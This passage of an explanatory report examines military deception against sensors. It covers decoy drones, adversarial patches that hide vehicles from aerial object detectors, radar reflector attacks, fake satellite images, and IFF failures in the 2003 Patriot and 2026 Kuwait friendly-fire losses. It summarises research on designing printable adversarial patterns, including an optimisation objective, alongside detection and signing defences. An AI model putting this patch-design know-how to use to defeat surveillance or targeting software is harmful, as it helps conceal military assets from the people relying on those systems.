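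Some decoys now carry cameras or receivers that locate Ukrainian air defences, so firing at one can reveal the battery's position. In 2024, British officials reported that some decoys carried explosive charges of up to 5 kilograms. *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025), from the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (HUR), described a newer decoy that could carry 15 kilograms, and in November 2026 HUR described the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a rear-facing camera to spot interceptors. HUR bases its findings at least partly on recovered wreckage. A crew that correctly recognises a Gerbera can therefore no longer assume it is harmless.

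## Altered objects and synthetic images seen from the air

Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers worked because drone operators mistook them for real ones. A coloured pattern on the roof of a car is meant to stop software from reporting the car, though an operator who saw the image would still recognise it. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) explains that drones collect more images than people can comfortably inspect, so software increasingly searches them first and passes its findings to an operator. The operator therefore never gets the chance to recognise an aircraft that the software misses.

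### From pixels to a score

An object detector is usually a neural network, which is software with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects such as cars. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's boxes are close to the human-drawn ones. Given a new image, the network measures simple features such as edges and colour contrasts and combines them into larger ones. Detectors in the widely used YOLO family also divide the image into a grid and output several candidate boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly its contents resemble any object the network has learned, and a score for each class, such as "car" or "aircraft". The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.4 or 0.5, and removes duplicates.

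As with a classifier's flags, a score of 0.9 does not mean that the box has a 90 percent chance of containing a car.

Every step from pixel to score is arithmetic, so anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how a slightly different colour at each point would change the score. The designer of an adversarial pattern starts with random colours, pastes them into many images, changes the colours a little in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, minimised

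L(P) = highest objectness score in the image with P + δ × N(P) + γ × T(P)

P is the pattern, N measures how far its colours are from those a printer can produce, and T measures how abruptly neighbouring colours change. The constants δ and γ set how much N and T count. Without these two terms, the result could be fine multicoloured noise that would not survive printing. The designer also varies the pattern's size, angle and brightness during design, because no two camera images of it will be exactly alike.

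Lowering the objectness score makes a detector miss an object that is present, while raising the score of the wrong class would make it misidentify the object. Adhikari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pattern made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian.

### Aircraft in archived images

Adhikari and colleagues, who included researchers from the Dutch defence ministry, tested patterns on about 850 Google Earth and satellite images of parked aircraft, using the YOLOv2 detector. They measured average precision, which combines the share of aircraft a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. They used the detector's results on the unaltered images as the reference, so those results scored 100 percent.

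A pattern covering 1 percent of the box around each aircraft cut average precision to 37.8 percent. A patch of random noise of the same size left it at 94.0 percent, so the pattern's design caused nearly all of the drop. When the pattern covered 4 percent of the box, average precision fell to 5.6 percent, but random noise alone reduced it to 52.3 percent because any large patch hides part of the aircraft. Without the random patch for comparison, the design's effect at this size would have appeared about twice as large as it was.

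Two changes that would have made the patterns more practical also made them less effective. A large pattern on the ground beside the aircraft lowered average precision only from 99.0 to 83.3 percent, and a less colourful version of the small pattern had much less effect than the bright one. An effective pattern is therefore easy to see in the image, and other software could search for it. The Dutch team was already working on a tool to flag suspected patterns for an operator.

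The researchers pasted the patterns into the images digitally and never tested printed versions. YOLOv2 is also nearly ten years old, so the experiment now mainly shows that the idea works on a known detector when the pattern appears in the image exactly as designed.

### Printed patterns on real cars

Du and colleagues, at two Australian universities, printed their patterns and photographed them from above. They trained YOLOv3, the next version of the same detector, on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. They recorded a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

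In the digital tests, a pattern on the roof lowered the objectness score by an average of 71 percent in the street and 88 percent in the car park. Random colours on the roof lowered it by 29 and 51 percent. Strips around the car, which leave the vehicle untouched, did best in the street, with a reduction of 81 percent.

The team then put paper prints measuring 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars, and laid strips 3.2 metres long on the ground. The table gives the average score with the print as a percentage of the same car's score without it, so a lower figure means a stronger effect.

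| Car | Street, roof, sun | Street, roof, shade | Street, roof, moving | Street, ground strips, sun | Car park, roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 25 | 26 | 34 | 43 | 51 (sun) |
| White | 29 | 20 | 29 | 75 | 75 (sun) |
| Blue | – | – | – | – | 21 (shade) |

A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the software's detection threshold. If the white car originally scored 0.9, the roof print would lower its score to about 0.26 on the sunny street and 0.67 in the sunny car park. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would miss the car in the street but still report it in the car park.

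The strips, which had worked best on screen, did worse than the roof prints on the real street. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that this is because the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car. Small placement errors or a change of viewpoint disturb it, whereas a roof print moves with the vehicle. Simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light also weakened most of the digital patterns. Patterns designed with such weather in mind lowered the scores less than those designed without it.

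In the physical test, Du and colleagues filmed the cars with optimised prints and with no print, but not with a random pattern, so some of the reduction may have come from covering the roof with any sheet of coloured paper. In their digital tests, random colours had produced two-fifths to three-fifths of the reduction that the optimised roof patterns did.

Satellite imagery motivated the study, but its cameras were at most 60 metres away. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the roof print would cover about four pixels by three, so most of the design would blur into a few colours. A ship's deck or a hangar roof has room for a much larger pattern, but the street and car park results provide little evidence about whether one would work in satellite images.

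### Newer detectors and stricter tests

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) made the conditions more realistic before testing. They printed and scanned a colour chart to see which colours their printer could produce, limited the pattern to the flat part of a roof, and removed detail too fine for a camera to capture from the air. They also compared each pattern with an ordinary design of the same size. The main tests used a simulated city seen from roughly 20 to 60 metres, and 2,534 views of three vehicles not used to design the patterns.

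YOLOv8n, a small version of a model released in 2023, was the most affected of the four detectors. With the optimised pattern on the roof, it failed on 6.3 percent of the vehicles it had otherwise found. With the ordinary design it failed on 3.7 percent, so optimisation added 2.6 percentage points. It added less for the other three.

Some other models were far more vulnerable. Segmentation models label every pixel as vehicle, road and so on, instead of drawing boxes. The pattern added 60 percentage points to the failure rate of one such model, DeepLabv3-R101, but fewer than two to that of another, SegFormer-B2. An attacker who doesn't know which model the other side uses can't predict how well the pattern will work. On a box truck, the pattern helped SegFormer-B0, a smaller relative of SegFormer-B2, find more of the vehicle. The model had overlooked much of the plain white box, and any object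 on top made the box look more like part of a vehicle.

The attack also looks more effective when the pattern is compared with the ordinary design than with a plain grey square of the same size. SegFormer-B0 failed on 12.7 percent of vehicles with the pattern, 8.2 percent with the grey square and 0.1 percent with the ordinary design.

The researchers also printed the patterns at reduced size, photographed them on die-cast model vehicles, and detected no transfer of the effect. Their statistical upper limit for the success rate was 13.3 percent, slightly above the 12.1 percent that the simulation had predicted. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that limit corresponds to no successes in about 21 trials, which is too few trials to show that the printed patterns were harmless or that the simulation was wrong.

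The two studies differ in too many ways to show that detectors have become harder to deceive since 2021. RetinaNet, a detector from 2017, was about as resistant as YOLOv8n in the 2026 tests, even though the researchers had designed the patterns directly against it. Their patterns also had to resemble an ordinary cargo design, and one pattern had to work on every vehicle from every angle. The researchers then dropped the second requirement and made a separate pattern for each of 24 images, which is impossible outside a laboratory because the pattern would have to be designed before the enemy took the photograph. SegFormer-B0 failed on all 24 images, whereas the general pattern had succeeded on ten of them.

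The number of physical tests is smaller than the literature suggests. Woo and Lee describe printed patterns on grey, white and blue cars as part of their own evaluation, but their table of physical results credits Du and colleagues, and the values and number of video frames match those in Du's study. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du's work as evidence that the attack survives printing, and Woo and Lee's as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results, although both conclusions rest on the same film of the same three cars.

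Other researchers cover the whole vehicle instead of part of the roof. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its camouflage reduced average precision by at least 47.1 percent on models it was not designed to fool. Detection confidence also fell when the researchers projected the camouflage onto scale models in front of a white board and photographed them with a smartphone, but these indoor conditions differ greatly from those in the field. Distance, fog and rain can all hide the details on which such camouflage depends, according to *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025).

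*VFACamou* (2026) describes patterned clothing meant to deceive both software and human observers viewing the wearer from a drone. If it reliably deceived people, human review would be a much weaker safeguard. The study tested the clothing against eight detectors, but lower detection rates in software do not show that a trained analyst would overlook the wearer.

Defenders can train their software on patterned vehicles. *ARMOR* (2026) proposes a way to do this for cameras that watch traffic from above, and tests it against attackers who know how the defence works. This is the right test for military use because an enemy may capture or buy a copy of the software.

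A surveillance drone also has more than one chance to detect a vehicle. Suppose a pattern hides the vehicle in 70 percent of video frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of detecting it in at least one of ten would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. Ten frames taken from the same angle within half a second are far from independent, so the real chance would be lower, but it should improve as the drone moves around the target. Woo and Lee recommend checking whether detections are consistent from frame to frame, since a vehicle that keeps disappearing while the road around it stays the same deserves a closer look. A laser that measures shape would add a different kind of evidence, though researchers have also attacked systems that combine cameras and lasers.

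### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar can make images at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses from successive points along its path, and a computer combines the echoes into one detailed picture. People find these pictures hard to read, so analysts rely more on automatic target recognition than they do with photographs. An attacker therefore has less need to make an alteration look natural.

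Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal corner reflectors on and around a vehicle such as a tank, and searched for positions that would make a classifier choose the wrong class. Each reflector has three plates that meet at right angles and send a radar wave back towards its source, much as the lens in a Parodiya drone does. The reflectors add bright points to the radar image. With four reflectors, the classifier AConvNet was wrong 69.1 percent of the time.

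Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction and could point each reflector straight at the radar. Lemeire and colleagues made the scenario more realistic by averaging over many directions instead. They still gave the attacker complete access to the classifier, and they write that nobody has yet validated such an attack with a real radar in flight.

A successful attack of this kind would make the classifier mislabel the vehicle but would not hide it. The reflectors make the image brighter, so an analyst would still know that something metallic was there and could order a photograph.

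### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Outside observers suggested that the tyres might protect the aircraft from small drones or make them less visible to heat-sensing cameras. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation, that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The War Zone, which reported her remarks, connected them with image-matching missiles, whose onboard software compares the camera's view with a stored picture as they near the target. The tyres break up the long straight edges of the wings and their contrast with the concrete, so the view may no longer match the picture.

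Moore's position makes this explanation credible, and the mechanism is plausible, but she gave no test results. Russian crews may also have had several purposes, or may simply have been trying whatever was available. Her remarks show that American officials regarded the tyres as a problem for recognition software, but not how often the tyres would cause a missile to miss.

Tyres are cruder than an optimised pattern, but the ground crew can use them without a printer or a copy of the enemy's software, and tyres keep their shape in rain. Developers can counter them by adding pictures of tyre-covered bombers to the training images or the stored references. The Russians could then rearrange the tyres, and each side would have to guess how far the other had adapted.

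The tyres became news because people easily recognised the aircraft beneath them. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones, and its published footage showed some drones reaching bombers that had tyres on their wings. Human pilots guided drones in that attack through cameras, so the footage shows that the tyres offered little protection against a person with a live picture, but it is poor evidence about automatic image matching.

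### Images that are false as a whole

Patterns and tyres change an object that a real camera photographs, but someone can also fabricate the photograph itself. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues published the first public collection of fake satellite images made for research into detecting them. *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021), which used the collection to test another detection method, reports that it contains 4,032 genuine colour images from Google Earth and an equal number of fakes, covering Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing. Each image is only 256 pixels wide and high.

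Zhao's team made the fakes with CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another. They trained it to reproduce how an urban area looks from above, then applied that appearance to a street map of a different place. The result could show the real street plan of one city with the buildings and vegetation of another. This makes the fake harder to spot than a random invention, because its roads match the map.

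*Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection* (2022) explains that Zhao's team also tried to detect the fakes using hand-chosen features. Later researchers let neural networks find the differences. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compares two types of network and concludes that considering the whole scene rather than small areas helps. Typical faults in synthetic images include repeated textures and abrupt changes in terrain, some of which are visible only when distant parts of the image are compared.

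A detector that scores well on Zhao's images may not do as well on other forgeries. The same program made all of the fakes, from three cities, and a detector could learn that program's peculiarities without learning much about forgery in general. Newer generators work differently. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, describes one that can produce satellite images of any part of the globe and add selected roads or buildings to existing images. A detector trained on the 2021 fakes might miss the newer images entirely.

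Governments were altering satellite images before such generators existed. In July 2014, four days after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers in the area. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial satellite images of the same places and concluded in 2015 that the ministry had given false dates and edited the pictures. Specialists in image forensics criticised one of the software tests Bellingcat used to detect editing. The finding about the dates was stronger because it relied on visible changes to the ground and vegetation, which anyone could compare.

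### Who controls the camera

Meier distinguishes between two military uses of images: as sensor output that analysts examine for information, and as a means of influencing viewers. He expects generative AI to have much more effect on the second use. The Russian images of 2014 are an example of that use, since the ministry showed them to journalists at a press briefing.

An intelligence service with its own satellites is much harder to deceive with a fabricated picture. It decides where its satellites point, receives the data over its own encrypted link, and can photograph the place again on a later pass. A forger would have to break into that system and alter every later image of the place consistently. Changing the scene on the ground is usually easier, since a wooden launcher or a tyre-covered bomber will appear in every genuine image.

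Many users fall between these cases because they buy images from commercial companies. Meier describes a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker breaks into the supply of commercial satellite images and inserts AI-generated ones. The buyer cannot verify the images, underestimates the enemy's strength in an area and suffers heavy losses there. Meier cites no actual case of this happening.

The scenario is a form of data injection, like the false radar picture that Israel may have sent to Syrian screens. Its weakest assumption is that the buyer checks nothing else. An army planning an attack would normally have drones, radio intercepts or a second supplier, and the false images would have to agree with all of them. The false images could do more damage in a remote area that nobody else was watching. Even there, the attacker would have to know in advance which images the buyer would order.

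Synthetic images could also replace some physical decoys. Meier describes an experiment with artificial pictures of HIMARS launchers, which Ukraine also copied in wood. Earlier generators tended to give such vehicles the wrong number of axles, but methods that follow the outline of a real vehicle reduce these mistakes. A forger could publish such pictures with false locations to make the enemy overestimate the number of launchers. The pictures would cost almost nothing but could mislead only someone who relied on images from the internet. A Russian drone flying over the supposed location would find an empty field instead of a wooden launcher.

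Fakes can also do harm through quantity. Meier suggests that an army could flood public channels with irrelevant or false images, either to exhaust the enemy's analysts or to bury a genuine photograph that reveals the position of an air-defence battery. Each image would not have to convince anyone for long. He acknowledges that producing realistic images in such numbers still requires people to check their quality, which limits the tactic for now.

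### Detection software and signed images

People are unreliable judges of synthetic images. Meier cites one study in which participants misclassified 38.7 percent of real and synthetic photographs, and another, with 1,276 participants, in which they were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. The pictures were of subjects such as faces, and image analysts who know a particular airfield well might do considerably better with a satellite image of it.

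Software can help detect fakes, but the chance that a flagged image is fake depends on how common fakes are at its source. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a program flags 95 percent of fakes and 5 percent of genuine images. On a social media channel where one image in five is fake, it would correctly flag 190 of every 1,000 images and wrongly flag 40, so 83 percent of flagged images would be fake. At an imagery company where an intruder has replaced one image in 1,000, it would flag 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine images in every 100,000, so less than 2 percent of flagged images would be fake.

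A flag at the company could still justify a second look, such as a request for the original data or a new photograph, but it would be a poor reason to discard the image. An unflagged image would also deserve less confidence than the 95 percent figure suggests, because a careful forger would run each fake through the available detection programs and release only the fakes that passed.

Signed provenance lets a recipient check an image without relying on its appearance. The camera or the supplier calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one pixel has changed since signing, the fingerprint no longer matches. The C2PA standard, developed by a group of technology and media companies, uses this method to attach a signed record of an image's origin and later edits.

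A digital signature on a satellite image can reveal only changes made after signing. Before a customer sees an image, the supplier normally corrects its geometry and adjusts its colours, and may join it to neighbouring images, all of which legitimately change the pixels. A signature added only after these steps would protect the image on its way to the customer, but an intruder who had reached the supplier's processing computers could get a false image signed. Signing the raw data on the satellite and recording every later step would make this harder, provided that the supplier kept the raw data for comparison.

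Such signatures would have helped against Meier's imagined attacker if he had inserted the images between the supplier and the army. They would help the public less. Many genuine photographs carry no signature, and a screenshot or an upload to social media often removes one, so a missing signature is only weak evidence of forgery. A government could also alter an image and sign it, and the signature would be valid because it proves only who signed the file.

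Like other forms of authentication, a signature does not protect against decoys, because a signed image of a wooden launcher is still authentic.

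## Electronic identification of friend and foe: Patriot in 2003 and Kuwait in 2026

An air-defence crew may have a minute to find out whose aircraft is approaching, whereas a buyer who doubts a satellite image can usually take an hour to check its signature. The crew's main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends a radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The interrogator calculates the distance from the reply time and attaches the reply to the radar track at that distance and bearing.

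### Replies that helped the enemy

The first British transponders of the Second World War answered any radar pulse on the right frequency, whoever had sent it. Many RAF bomber crews left theirs on over Germany because they wrongly believed that the signals interfered with radar-guided searchlights. German stations learned to trigger the transponders and track the replies. Because a transponder transmits its own signal, its reply weakens with the square of the distance, while a radar echo weakens with the fourth power. The Germans could therefore follow a bomber from much further away when its transponder was on.

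By 1944 British night fighters were doing the same to German aircraft, with a device called Perfectos. German crews could escape it by switching off their transponders, but then their own gunners had no electronic way of recognising them.

Over Vietnam, American aircraft triggered the Soviet-made transponders in North Vietnamese MiG fighters. Radar planes did this from 1967, and a few years later some F-4 Phantom fighters carried their own equipment for it, called Combat Tree, which let their crews identify aircraft they couldn't yet see. No American aircraft carried a Soviet transponder, so a reply was strong evidence of an enemy.

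An enemy could also copy replies. The early sets answered with one of a few fixed patterns, so a captured transponder could have passed as friendly. Later unencrypted modes reply with a number that commanders can change, but anyone listening can repeat it.

Mode 4, which Western forces used for decades, added encryption. Friendly forces share a secret key and change it regularly. The transponder answers only questions made with that key, and the correct answer varies with each question. If each answer had 16 possible forms, an impostor would guess one correctly one time in 16, but four in a row only once in 65,536. An enemy could still, in principle, record a genuine question and resend it, causing friendly aircraft in range to answer and reveal their positions.

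Mode 5, which replaced Mode 4 in American and other NATO forces from about 2020, includes the time of day in the calculation, so a recorded question or reply soon expires. It also spreads its signal over a wider band, which makes it harder to detect and jam. The transponder can add its position and an individual number to the reply. It can also answer a last query before a shot, even if the crew has set it to standby.

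These changes make false friends much rarer, but they require the two clocks to agree. Military aircraft commonly set their clocks by satellite navigation (GNSS), so interference with it could in principle stop a genuine friend from answering correctly, unless its clock stays accurate without the satellite signal.

### How much silence proves

Suppose an air-defence unit is watching 100 friendly aircraft and one hostile one. Two percent of the friendly aircraft fail to reply, and the hostile one never replies. On average three aircraft are silent, so

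P(hostile | silent) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 100) = 1/3.

Before it was queried, each aircraft had about a 1 percent chance of being hostile. A failure to reply multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 50, but two of the three silent aircraft are still friends.

A valid reply is far more conclusive. If a hostile aircraft could forge one only once in 1,000 attempts, a friend would be 980 times as likely as an enemy to give a valid reply, and an aircraft that did so would have about a 1 in 98,000 chance of being hostile.

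Suppose that interference raises the failure rate among the friendly aircraft to 20 percent. Twenty friendly aircraft are then silent along with the one enemy, so the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile falls to 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A unit that still assumed a 2 percent failure rate would see 21 silent aircraft and conclude that about 19 were hostile. The enemy can cause this error without forging any signals, and badly maintained transponders can cause it too.

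Interrogating an aircraft again after it fails to reply helps less than it seems to. If each interrogation had an independent 2 percent chance of going unanswered, a friendly aircraft would fail to answer three in a row only eight times in a million. But a transponder without power can't answer any of them, so further missed replies add almost no evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

Unencrypted codes can also make a failure to reply a sign that an aircraft is friendly instead of hostile. If the hostile aircraft had copied the current code and always replied, the only aircraft that didn't reply would be friendly ones with faulty transponders.

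### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed both crew members. (Official records use Greenwich time and give the date as 22 March.) The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry. The inquiry board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

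The Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base, had just begun to descend from about 5,500 metres. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

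The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional training, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the software analysed. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

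The missing reply was already part of the classification, so the crew's own interrogation of the aircraft could add little. A crew that saw "missile" on the screen and then "no reply" might think that two separate facts agreed, when both depended on the same failed transponder. The inquiry summary doesn't record how the crew weighed them. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

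The board inferred that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report this one or log a fault. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were set correctly.

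The aircrew therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft with failed IFF. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF after take-off by answering a query from a control authority, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Both measures would let an aircrew discover that its transponder was not responding before a missile operator did.

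The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain, and counted their absence as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, Mode 1 would have failed too, because a second mode in the same transponder helps only when a fault leaves that mode working.

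More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence summary says the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew had one minute to decide, while The Cove puts the interval from classification to destruction at three minutes. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, and the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

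The American and British accounts agree on the facts but stress different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM) attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and named the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The British account explains more, since some transponders will always fail, and this failure was fatal because the software and the rules treated a descending aircraft with no transponder signal as a missile.

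### One enemy missile for every 4,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) examined the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Its full report is secret, but the published summary describes three friendly-fire incidents. In two, Patriots fired at coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In the third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

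Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since exercises had repeatedly shown the same problem. It also found that the links between Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships could not reliably combine their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, a 2 percent IFF failure rate would leave 80 friendly aircraft failing to reply for every enemy missile, so an object that didn't reply would have only about a 1 percent chance of being hostile. For that chance to reach 50 percent, no more than one friendly aircraft in 4,000 could fail to reply.

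The crew is in a better position than this calculation implies, because an object's speed and flight path also count as evidence. But the criteria have to be strict enough to offset odds of 1 to 4,000. To make the chances even, a flight path has to be 4,000 times as common among hostile missiles as among friendly aircraft, and friendly aircraft routinely descend towards air bases.

The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two mistaken engagements would be fewer than one per million. At that rate, a rehearsal with 10,000 observations would have had less than a 1 percent chance of producing a mistaken engagement. Testers could therefore have seen IFF perform poorly, as they did, without ever seeing it lead to a shootdown.

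Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, in which a slow crew might be overwhelmed, but it suited a sky full of friendly aircraft badly. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system. (How far people can correct an automated aid that they have learned to trust is a separate question.)

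Neither inquiry attributed these losses to Iraqi deception. The RAF board traced the Tornado's lack of an identification signal to the aircraft's own equipment, and Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as a missile were broad enough to include the aircraft. The evidence is less complete for the other incidents, since the Defense Science Board noted that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

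### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Just after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to mistaken fire from Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Iran also claimed the shootdown, but the American and Kuwaiti admissions are much stronger evidence because both governments had reason to prefer a different explanation.

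Within a day, people familiar with the matter blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, not the ground-fired missiles that "air defences" suggests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single pilot had launched three missiles, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. The Journal's account came from three sources who knew the investigation's first findings, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

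Later reports support the fighter explanation. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also attributed the shootdown to a Kuwaiti jet. Valduga (2026) adds in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação Epic Fury* that specialists who examined images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the aircraft. A Kuwaiti fighter was therefore probably responsible, though CENTCOM has not confirmed it.

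Nobody has publicly explained why the pilot fired, or said whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, whether the pilot sent an IFF question, whether his aircraft had the right codes, or what a controller on the ground had told him. Kuwait's military said the two countries had taken "joint technical measures" afterwards. That could mean they had found an equipment fault or had only tightened their procedures.

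Official reviews have not filled these gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses but gives no cause. The Pentagon inspector general's report it cites covers April to June, which starts a month too late to include the losses. In late September, Valduga said the investigation was still open.

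A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the incident was "perplexing". A pilot on an air-defence mission should first send an IFF query, then identify the aircraft by eye if there is no friendly reply. He thought it hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft, and did not think a missing reply justified firing at aircraft that were merely flying along. He inferred from the crews' survival that heat-seeking missiles had hit the aircraft from behind. If so, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to see the aircraft, though this is one outsider's reconstruction.

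If each F-15E had an independent 2 percent chance of a transponder fault, the chance of all three failing together would be eight in a million. A single cause that affected all three is far more likely, such as wrong codes in the Kuwaiti jet, a controller's instruction, or a pilot who never queried their transponders. The pilot might also have queried one aircraft and assumed that the other two belonged with it.

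Some commentators wondered whether the pilot had acted maliciously, but Sandboxx's *Why ejecting from an F-15E aircraft sucks* reported no evidence of that. None of these accounts reports that Iran falsified an identification or interfered with IFF. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. Fear and haste make a mistake plausible but don't establish which mistake occurred.

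American forces had made a similar error 15 months earlier. Task & Purpose's *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible 'friendly fire' incident* reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F fighters and destroyed one. The destroyed fighter was returning to its carrier from operations against the Houthis in Yemen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

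### Telling a fault from interference

When one aircraft doesn't reply, a battery can't tell from the silence alone whether the transponder has lost power, the codes are wrong, somebody is jamming the signal or the aircraft is hostile. A pattern of missing replies across several aircraft and interrogators can help identify the cause.

A dead transponder does not reply to any interrogator, while other aircraft nearby still reply. If the battery has the wrong codes, almost no aircraft replies to it, but they reply to other interrogators normally. Jamming should affect many aircraft at once, especially those in the jammer's direction, and may also appear as noise in the receiver.

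Suppose that 10 of 50 friendly aircraft fall silent together. If each aircraft had an independent 2 percent chance of a fault, exactly 10 would fail about once in 20 million times. If interference gave each aircraft a 20 percent chance of falling silent, exactly 10 would do so about 14 percent of the time. This all but rules out independent faults, but it does not prove that an enemy is responsible, because a mistake in distributing the day's codes could also silence several aircraft together.

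This kind of check requires a view of other aircraft and contact with other units. The Patriot crew in 2003 had poor contact with other units and only about a minute to act, so it could hardly have made the comparison before firing. An enemy could also imitate an ordinary fault by interfering with only one aircraft, although that would be harder to arrange.

Investigators have more time, but they may still be unable to tell what happened. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. Stephen N R, in *Iranian missile or friendly fire?*, describes the conflicting accounts that followed. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon suspected an Iranian missile, while other American media reported that another US fighter might have shot it down. President Trump did not rule out a technical fault. An Iranian news agency claimed the shootdown,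 then withdrew the claim. Iran's military command then said its air-defence data showed that another F-16 had fired, but Iran did not publish the data. Two days after the loss, CENTCOM had not announced a cause.

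## Checking one sensor against another

The usual argument for using several sensors against spoofing is that an enemy may fool one but will struggle to fool them all at once. A second sensor adds a great deal of evidence, provided nothing can make both wrong together.

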